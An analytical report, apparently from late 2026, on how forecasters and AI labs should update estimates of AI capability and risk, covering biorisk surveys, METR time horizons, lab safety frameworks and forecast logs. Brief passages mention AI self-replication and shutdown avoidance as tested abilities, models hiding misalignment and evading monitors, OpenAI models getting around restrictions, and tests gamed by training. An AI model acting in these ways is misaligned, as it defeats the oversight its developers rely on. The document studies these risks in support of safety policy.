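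Tests for dangerous abilities were an exception. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such a demonstration. Another very informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

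The study was small, and its participants held unusually firm views. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff helped find the concerned group. Someone who puts the risk at 3% because they don't know what to think might learn more from an ordinary capability result than either group expected to learn.

### Biological risk after an early result

The clearest evidence comes from biology, where researchers asked people how much a specific AI ability would change their risk forecasts, and AI turned out to have that ability already. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated how that probability would change in 13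 scenarios for what AI could do, including several in which it reached a given test result by early 2026.

In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix failed laboratory experiments. Other scenarios concerned how many non-experts would become able to make live influenza virus with AI's help.

| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
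|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden help, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, developers would also have to keep the weights of their frontier models private. The experts thought this combination would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

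Most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

The limit on foreseeable worry provides a check on whether these answers are consistent. A fivefold rise in risk, from 0.3% to 1.5%, is reasonable only if the experts had given the result at most a 20% chance of arriving by early 2026, and their expected dates suggest that they had. Group medians need not follow this arithmetic exactly. Taken literally, the answers imply that the o3 result should have added 1.2 percentage points to the estimated annual risk. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that is at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

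Two considerations favor a smaller increase. Experts who imagined an AI that could match top virologists may have assumed it would have other abilities that o3 lacked. Answering questions about failed experiments is also different from helping an untrained person carry out an experiment, which a later study tested directly.

### A surprise in the other direction

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from summer 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters had predicted. The table gives the share of novices who completed all three tasks.

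| Forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, although the differences between groups of forecasters are uncertain because the groups were small. About four novices succeeded with AI and five without it, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. If the true success rate with AI were 10%, a trial of this size would still produce four or fewer successes about one time in ten. However, the result is incompatible with the median forecast of 27%.

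Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and again estimated the risk that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell by only a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though the success rate in the group using AI was less than a fifth of the median forecast.

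That seems a reasonable response, since whether novices can make a virus is only one part of the risk. The forecasters also expected to respond moderately to a bad result. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI in a repeat of the trial and 5% without it, their median risk would be 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. (They didn't expect either result soon, and their median forecast for the group using AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.)

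The first survey took place after August 2025, when o3's virology result was already public. If forecasters had followed the conditional forecasts in the earlier study, their median should have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. The two studies used different groups and slightly different questions, and the later group may have been allowing for new safeguards. Still, the comparison suggests that people may not revise their estimates as they said they would, perhaps because the ability seems less alarming once they know which model has it. Carlsmith noticed the same tendency and wondered whether a feared ability seems less frightening when it arrives in an otherwise ordinary world.

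Forecasters' accuracy was again only weakly related to their beliefs about harm. The 15 who best predicted the trial's results started with a median risk estimate of 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group. That difference is small compared with the spread of opinion, since the middle half of all estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

### Two responses to fast progress in 2026

In August, Ajeya Cotra chose not to automatically raise her probabilities of extreme outcomes, even though AI was reaching her milestones faster than she had predicted. One such outcome is "parity", the point at which the leading AI company would be better off losing all its human technical staff than its AI agents. Her Planned Obsolescence post explains that she chose the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that easily specified tasks are also easier for AI. Early success on them would therefore be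 fairly likely whether parity was one year away or ten, so the likelihood ratio between those two timelines is close to one.

The AI Futures Project reacted much more strongly in November, when METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic led the group to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues called it incredibly urgent to pause or slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

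It was reasonable for the AI Futures Project to move further than Cotra did, because it had METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which came out after she wrote. That estimate is uncertain, but it is much more relevant to the question of parity than success at a video game is.

But an earlier date alone does not justify a pause. Lifland and colleagues also argue that companies are not on track to align such an AI, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe. These claims are about the harm that could follow once such an AI exists, and METR's estimate supports them mainly by implying that there is less time to fix the problems. Someone who accepts the 2027 date but puts the chance of a resulting catastrophe at only one in a thousand could reasonably oppose a pause.

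Cotra is closer to the AI Futures Project on policy than her caution about probabilities suggests. She thinks society is profoundly unprepared, and she welcomed efforts to make a deliberate slowdown possible. A risk that already justifies preparation doesn't have to rise further before people act on it.

### When limited ability is the main reason for low risk

A capability surprise changes an estimate of risk most when the estimate is low mainly because people think AI can't do much harm yet. Anthropic's case for the safety of its models has come to depend heavily on limited capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misaligned AI by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It later claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to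 prevent a catastrophe if it had.

In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

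The table gives an invented example of why the reason for a low estimate matters. Each probability assumes that the conditions to its left hold.

| Main reason for low risk | Capable enough | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Limited ability, after a surprise | 40% | 20% | 50% | 4% |
| Good alignment and safeguards | 80% | 1% | 25% | 0.2% |
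| Good alignment and safeguards, after a surprise | 100% | 1% | 25% | 0.25% |

Both estimates start at 0.2%. After a surprise about ability, one rises to 4% and the other to 0.25%. The real difference could be larger, because a more capable model may also be better at hiding misalignment and evading safeguards. Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that its models' abilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

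Evidence that AI's abilities are limited has also become harder to collect. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The results were consistent with steady progress, and the model made poor choices on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that conclusion on trends, observations and a little information from Anthropic as well as on test scores. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" that month, and that its best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguished between models.

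In November, METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Such a judgement applies to particular models and becomes less reliable as their successors improve. Suppose testers decide that a model would need a time horizon two doublings longer to be dangerous. That margin would last nearly 14 months at METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, but only about seven months at the 110 days it reported in November. Both figures assume steady growth, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk of losing control of AI even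 over a period of months, because self-improving AI might suddenly become able to overpower states.

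## What should a lab do when a model outperforms its prediction?

If a company relies on its models being too weak to cause a catastrophe, it needs to know roughly how capable the next one will be before training it. Developers can predict some results of training accurately and others hardly at all.

### Predicting the loss

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. The model gives each possible next piece a probability. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually followed. This is the log score with its sign reversed, so a lower loss means better predictions.

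A scaling law describes how the loss falls as training grows. Its usual form is

loss = *c* + *aC*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the amount of computation, or compute. The constant *c* is a floor that more compute can't remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers estimate the constants by training a series of small models. Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the smallest model's loss is 2.00 above the floor. Models with 10 and 100 times as much compute will be 1.78 and 1.59 above it, and the developer can predict 1.26 for a model with 10,000 times as much.

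According to OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs that used at most a thousandth. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were fairly accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Excluding the hardest problems matters because results from small models reveal least about them, and a surprise there would be most worrying.

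### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that a developer can predict a model's overall loss but not its particular abilities. They compared this to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day's weather. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly.

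The clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Google's programming models improved only slightly as their size grew a hundredfold, but when it then doubled, their success rate on one problem rose from 6% of attempts to 13%.

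In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps in model performance come from how answers are scored. For example, a ten-step answer might earn a mark only if all ten steps are right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden leap when the whole task is scored all-or-nothing. When Schaeffer and his co-authors scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, the improvement looked much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the sudden abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

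Scoring doesn't seem to explain every surprise. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit. And for many dangerous abilities, partial success is of little use to an attacker. For example, an exploit that fails at the last step doesn't give the attacker access to the system.

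A lab could forecast a model's accuracy on each step of a task, which tends to improve smoothly, and then convert it into the chance of completing the whole task. The conversion magnifies small forecasting errors. If a lab expects 90% accuracy on each of ten independent steps and the model gets 95%, the model completes the whole task about 60% of the time instead of 35%.

### Predicting benchmarks and agents

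More recently, researchers have tried to predict benchmark scores directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a simple law relating benchmark accuracy to training compute. However, a finished model's scores also depend on post-training, when developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score developers can get from a model with a given amount of pretraining in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Using about 7,000 models, they fitted a curve that 98% of models at each level of compute should score below, then checked it against models released a few months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, newer models kept scoring above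 the curve.

If ten of the next hundred models score above this kind of curve when only two should, the lab should suspect that training methods have changed and fit a new curve. Zhang and colleagues' main checks cover only open-weight models (those anyone can download) up to March 2025, and each tests predictions only one period ahead. They therefore don't show that a lab could predict its next frontier model's performance a year in advance.

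A lab can also revise its forecast during training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes fitting a curve to results from early in a run and extending it to about four times as much compute. In post-training, the method extended the curve to only about twice as much compute, with an average error of around 4% of the measure's range. Even the shorter forecast would give a safety team some warning before the run finished.

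Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are harder to predict. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found only seven systems with both a public compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems lacked a compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon. An AI company knows how much compute it used, but it has few past agents of its own to learn from. One workaround is to convert a general ability score into a time horizon, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* does for two Claude models, using scores that had to be read off a chart.

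A lab can also underestimate a large model if it has tried a new method only in a small run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help little or even do harm in small runs but help a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, one method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger.

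### Compute and loss as warning signs

Training compute has become a weaker guide to ability as researchers have found better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of three- to fourfold yearly gains in efficiency. At those rates, a given amount of compute would achieve after two years what would have taken nine to 16 times as much at the start.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company that retested only models above the law's threshold could miss an important advance.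 Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research.

Loss reflects better pretraining methods as well as more compute. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he proposed loss as a measure that companies could share. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss in his figures fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. In February someone extending the old trend would have expected the loss to fall by 0.018 by the end of the year, but the new pace implies a fall of 0.13.

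This break doesn't refute scaling laws, which predict a run's loss from its compute, assuming the same method. A trend over time also depends on how much the company spends and how quickly its methods improve. The break may also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

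Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful answers. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, summarises Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan suggests also tracking the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

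Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave Ganguli and colleagues' problem unsolved. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes, Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". (Davidmanheim also points out that companies divide text into pieces of different sizes, so their losses per piece aren't comparable.)

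### What the safety frameworks require

AI companies' safety frameworks set out what the companies will do as their models become more dangerous. Most contain capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds these thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

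The frameworks change often. One purpose of OpenAI's 2023 framework was to forecast catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet newer laws, lists the evidence the company uses to assess risk. The list ranges from model tests to market analyses but does not name capability forecasts. The document is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three companies have signed this voluntary code, which they can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

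The table compares the main rules, with dates where a company has replaced or loosened an earlier one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Informal forecasts of gains before the next full tests (2024) | One of the 2023 framework's purposes | No separate forecast, but alert levels anticipate further progress | Estimated dates for exceeding the highest risk tier reached so far, where foreseeable |
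| Retesting | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of better elicitation (2024); risk reports every three to six months (2026) | After each doubling of effective compute (2023); before deployment (2026) | Aim of testing after a sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (2024); regularly (2025) | Lighter tests at points the company sets; updated reports at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions |
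| Margin | A sixfold buffer in effective compute (2023) | "Appropriate safety margins", with no fixed size | An alert level below the critical level | A margin that allows for later improvements, weak elicitation and the accuracy of past assessments |
| Response to a surprise | Stronger safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold | May treat a threshold as crossed if it can't rule this out | A response plan; more frequent tests or a lower alert level if progress is too fast for the buffer | An updated report if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold |

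Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more compute, has been growing 10.7-fold a year by Epoch AI's figures. At that pace it quadruples in seven months, so Anthropic's rule of testing after each fourfold increase would leave seven months between tests. METR's time horizon, which was doubling every 110 days in November 2026, would almost quadruple in that time. Anthropic's separate six-month limit would have required a test sooner, but only after much of that growth had happened.

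Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to an explicit rule for capability surprises, because it allows the company to test more often or change the alert level when progress makes its buffer inadequate. The EU code addresses forecasts most fully and is the only one of the four that tells companies to consider the accuracy of past assessments. But it doesn't give a method for using past errors to set a margin. Companies also only have to publish a summary of their frameworks, so outsiders may never see the forecasts.

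### A margin based on past errors

Suppose a company decides that a model with a 50% time horizon of 64 hours would need much stronger safeguards. It tests its best model every 90 days and wants those safeguards ready before any model reaches 64 hours.

The margin has to cover the growth the company expects before the next test and the error in its forecast. At one doubling every 110 days, the expected growth is 0.8 doublings. The worst underestimate in the company's last ten forecasts of this kind was 1.5 doublings. If the errors come from a stable process, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the next forecast will underestimate growth by more than that.

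Together, these make a margin of 2.3 doublings, which puts the alert level at 64 ÷ 2^2.3, or about 13 hours. A model that reaches 13 hours is still far below the threshold, but the company has to prepare as though the next model could cross it.

Suppose the next model beats its forecast by two doublings. That is the largest error on record, so the margin grows to 2.8 doublings and the alert level falls to about nine hours. The table shows how the testing schedule affects both levels, assuming forecast errors stay the same size.

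| Time between tests | Alert level before the surprise | Alert level after it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 hours | 13 hours |
| 90 days | 13 hours | 9 hours |
| 180 days | 7 hours | 5 hours |

In practice, testing more often would help more than this, because forecasts over shorter periods should have smaller errors.

Ten past forecasts are too few for a strong guarantee. A company using this method needs at least 19, all from comparable models and tests, to keep the chance that the next error exceeds its margin to at most 5%. If AI has started to speed up research, past errors may understate future ones, and the company should widen its margin instead of waiting for a bad miss.

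Anthropic's 2023 rule had the same structure. The company planned to test after each fourfold rise in effective compute, with a sixfold buffer. If it tested on schedule, that left a factor of 1.5 for everything else, which is little protection against a model that gains more from a given increase in compute than its predecessors did.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to decide what to do about a model near a threshold in its safety policy. The policy required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three months earlier, in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had written that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need these safeguards.

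In one of Anthropic's tests, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those using only the internet. Anthropic had judged that the added risk would be acceptable up to 2.8 times and significant at five times. The result was only about 10% below the acceptable limit, and it came from a small group of people.

Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. The safeguards included classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous conversations) and controls to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic called the decision precautionary and provisional, and said it could remove the safeguards if further tests showed they weren't needed.

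The danger now looks smaller than it did, because AI gave novices no measurable advantage in Active Site's laboratory trial. That doesn't make the decision wrong, since the results weren't available in May 2025 and the trial didn't test every way a model might help. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out danger should expect some false alarms.

### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

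A larger surprise came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model specifically for this, and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

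The model's overall ability had risen much less sharply. By Anthropic's calculation, its best models up to Opus 4.6 had improved by 13.6 points a year on its capability index, and Mythos was 5.8 points above that trend. That put the model about five months ahead of schedule. A forecast of the index alone would have given little warning of the roughly 90-fold increase in successful exploits that accompanied this moderate gain. If an exploit takes 20 steps, raising the success rate on each step from 75% to 94% would be enough to produce an increase that large.

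Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's safety policy had no formal threshold for hacking and didn't require this decision. The response seems sensible, but a policy that covers only the dangers a lab expected can't guarantee a good response to others.

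Anthropic also had to decide what to expect from its next models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought one result should hardly change the best estimate of the trend. A repeat would be less likely if Anthropic had been catching up with its competitors or had made an unusually large increase in training compute. (Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger.) It would be more likely if AI was learning general skills that would keep accelerating, or was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Claude Opus 4.7 was then only one point above the old trend, but it was less capable than Mythos, so its result was weak evidence of how fast the frontier was moving.

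The company was right to restrict access before it knew which explanation was correct, because the exploits were dangerous whether or not Mythos was a one-off. A surprise can justify changing safeguards immediately even if the forecast should change only slightly.

### OpenAI's Astra and its new review stages

OpenAI had more warning about its Astra model. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a "High" capability, and also during development for a "Critical" one. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

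OpenAI first announced that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September 2026 that it had. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to be given this rating, and the company said it needed stronger safeguards.

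OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models to check their behaviour and the safeguards. This is sensible when forecasts are uncertain, because each smaller run provides information before the company commits to the large one. Small runs can still miss abilities that appear only at scale, so the large run needs checkpoints too.

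OpenAI considered the original 2023 version of its framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are thorough, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation.

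In November, after incidents in which models got around restrictions, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in a contained environment. During internal deployment, staff can use it while the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. External deployment adds protections against misuse by the public. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

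The stages make it easier for the company to respond to a surprise, since it can keep the model at its current stage until it understands the result. They also cover risks that arise before release. If a company tests a model only just before selling it, employees may already have been using a dangerous system for months. The company still needs forecasts, though, because stronger security can take a long time to build. If that security is missing at a review, the company can only delay the model.

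A company could agree on its responses in advance, using its record of past errors.

| Test result | Response |
|---|---|
| Below the alert level, with an error no larger than past ones | Record the error and keep to the testing schedule |
| Below the alert level, but the largest underestimate so far | Check the measurement, increase the margin, test sooner and look for an explanation before the next large run |
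| Above the alert level | Prepare stronger safeguards now and run more thorough tests |
| The company can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold | Treat it as crossed and keep the model at its current stage until the safeguards are ready |
| Much weaker than forecast | Improve elicitation and retest before relaxing anything |

A low score may only reflect poor elicitation. OpenAI's governance framework treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. If repeated tests with better elicitation confirm the low score, the lab should lower its forecast.

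### False alarms and late thresholds

Stronger safeguards make models more expensive to run and inconvenience customers, most of whom are harmless. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers increased the cost of running the model by nearly 24% and made it refuse about an additional 0.4% of ordinary requests. A model may block legitimate questions from vaccine researchers, for example. These drawbacks can be reduced. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had halved the classifiers' false alarms since releasing Opus 4.

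In the worked example, the company prepares stronger safeguards when its model reaches 13 hours. Its central forecast is that a model won't reach 64 hours for another eight months, so the company usually pays for protection long before it is necessary. If waiting three months would save $20 million, but a model crossing the threshold in that time would cause the world an expected loss of $1 billion, acting early is worthwhile whenever the chance of crossing exceeds 2%.

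A company may weigh early action differently from society, because most of the loss from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on other people. If acting early benefits society once the chance of such a loss exceeds 2%, a company that would bear only a tenth of the loss benefits only when the chance exceeds 20%. Between 2% and 20%, the company benefits from waiting even though society doesn't. This gives companies a reason to set thresholds high, leave them vague, or change them when a model gets close to them.

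There are signs of this pressure, though none proves that a company moved a threshold to avoid acting. About a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude some insider threats. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The company's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped it strike a good balance. Faster automated tests could let a company retest more often but can also leave less time to investigate a strange result.

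Judgement becomes more important as tests become too easy. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3, but thought the decision process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next major model. Most companies' thresholds also leave room for interpretation, though METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores. A numerical threshold is harder to reinterpret after an unwelcome result, but the score can be a poor measure of danger, and a company can train its model to score well or badly on a known test.

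Companies could reduce the problem by fixing the alert threshold, the margin and the response before they test a model, and having an outside group check any later change. A higher threshold may be right, for instance if a trial shows that an ability is less useful to attackers than people feared. But the company should have to publish that evidence and apply the new threshold only from its next model on, so that it can't escape the safeguards it promised for the current one.

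## What record-keeping would make updating systematic?

In December 2024 the *National Law Review* published 65 expert predictions about AI and law in 2025. The Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* explains how a team split them into 141 claims and checked each one. The experts had given no probabilities, firm deadlines or criteria for checking, and many of the claims were so vague that they could hardly be wrong. Even careful grading can't show how to adjust the next forecast from such a record, because the experts needed to supply the missing information when they made their predictions.

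### A forecast log

A forecaster can avoid the problem by filling in a log entry before anyone knows the result. Here is an invented one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Longest 50% time horizon that METR reports by 30 June 2027 on its November 2026 tasks |
| Starting value | 27 hours, from November 2026 |
| Forecast | 10% below 40 hours, 25% below 60, 50% below 95, 75% below 150, 90% below 260 |
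| Reasons | Recent growth mostly continues, but companies find it harder to train models on very long tasks |
| Simple baseline | One doubling every 110 days: median of 110 hours, 32% chance of more than 150 |
| Resolution | METR's central estimate. If METR changes its tasks, the question counts only if METR has run at least three models on both sets |
| Grader | A named person outside the forecasting team |
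| Scoring date | 14 July 2027 |

The resolution rule deserves the most care. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that argued for human-level AI by 2027 and expected open-source models to fade. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks the open-source prediction as wrong because the best open models were only three to six months behind. A reader objected that they were still far behind and that investors clearly valued the leaders' advantage. The scorecard's author partly agreed, since "fade" and "no lasting advantage" are different claims. He had already said he would reopen the verdict if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models, but he set that threshold two years after the prediction. If Aschenbrenner had set a threshold in 2024, there would have been much less to argue about.

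The forecaster should never edit an old entry. If they change their mind, they add a second entry with its own date and reasons, and the grader scores both.

Suppose METR reports 200 hours, which is at about the 83rd percentile of the forecast. The forecaster gave a 25% chance to more than 150 hours and the baseline gave 32%, so the baseline scored better by about 0.4 bits. One question proves little, but the total after 40 questions would show whether the forecaster's reasoning adds anything to a trend line. Scoring on set dates matters because people otherwise tend to score themselves after a success.

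The forecaster then assigns each miss a cause from a fixed list: a change in measurement, an out-of-date starting value, an ambiguous question, bad luck, a wrong parameter or a wrong structure. Bad luck is tempting to choose too often, and the log can be used to check for this. Over 40 questions, a calibrated forecaster should have about eight results outside the 80% interval, so someone who has 16 and attributes them all to bad luck has misclassified several.

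Sorting misses by type also shows forecasters what to change. The State of AI Report (2026) found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Other predictions got the trend right but named the wrong company. Timing errors call for later dates or wider ranges, and wrong picks call for predictions that don't name a winner.

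Finally, the forecaster publishes the old forecast, the new one and the reason for the change side by side, so readers can tell whether the revision came from new evidence or from correcting an error in the model. The AI Futures Project does much of this in posts such as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

### Committing to an update in advance

A forecaster can also make a conditional commitment by writing down beforehand how each possible result would affect their later forecasts. The example below uses the same question about METR's time horizon. The capability forecast is the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028, and the risk forecast is the chance of an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 100,000 people by the end of 2030.

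| METR's record on 30 June 2027 | Probability | Capability forecast afterwards | Risk forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 hours | 25% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 60 to 150 hours | 50% | 24% | 1.4% |
| Above 150 hours | 25% | 40% | 2.2% |
| Weighted average, which must equal today's forecast | | 25% | 1.5% |

If the forecaster currently put the risk at 1%, they would have to change either that estimate or the planned updates before METR reported anything.

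If the result is 200 hours, the forecaster has committed to forecasts of 40% and 2.2%. They can still say that 60% is right, but they have to log a further reason, such as new evidence that AI has become good at choosing experiments. They have also committed to lowering both forecasts if the record is below 60 hours, a change people are less likely to announce without a prior promise.

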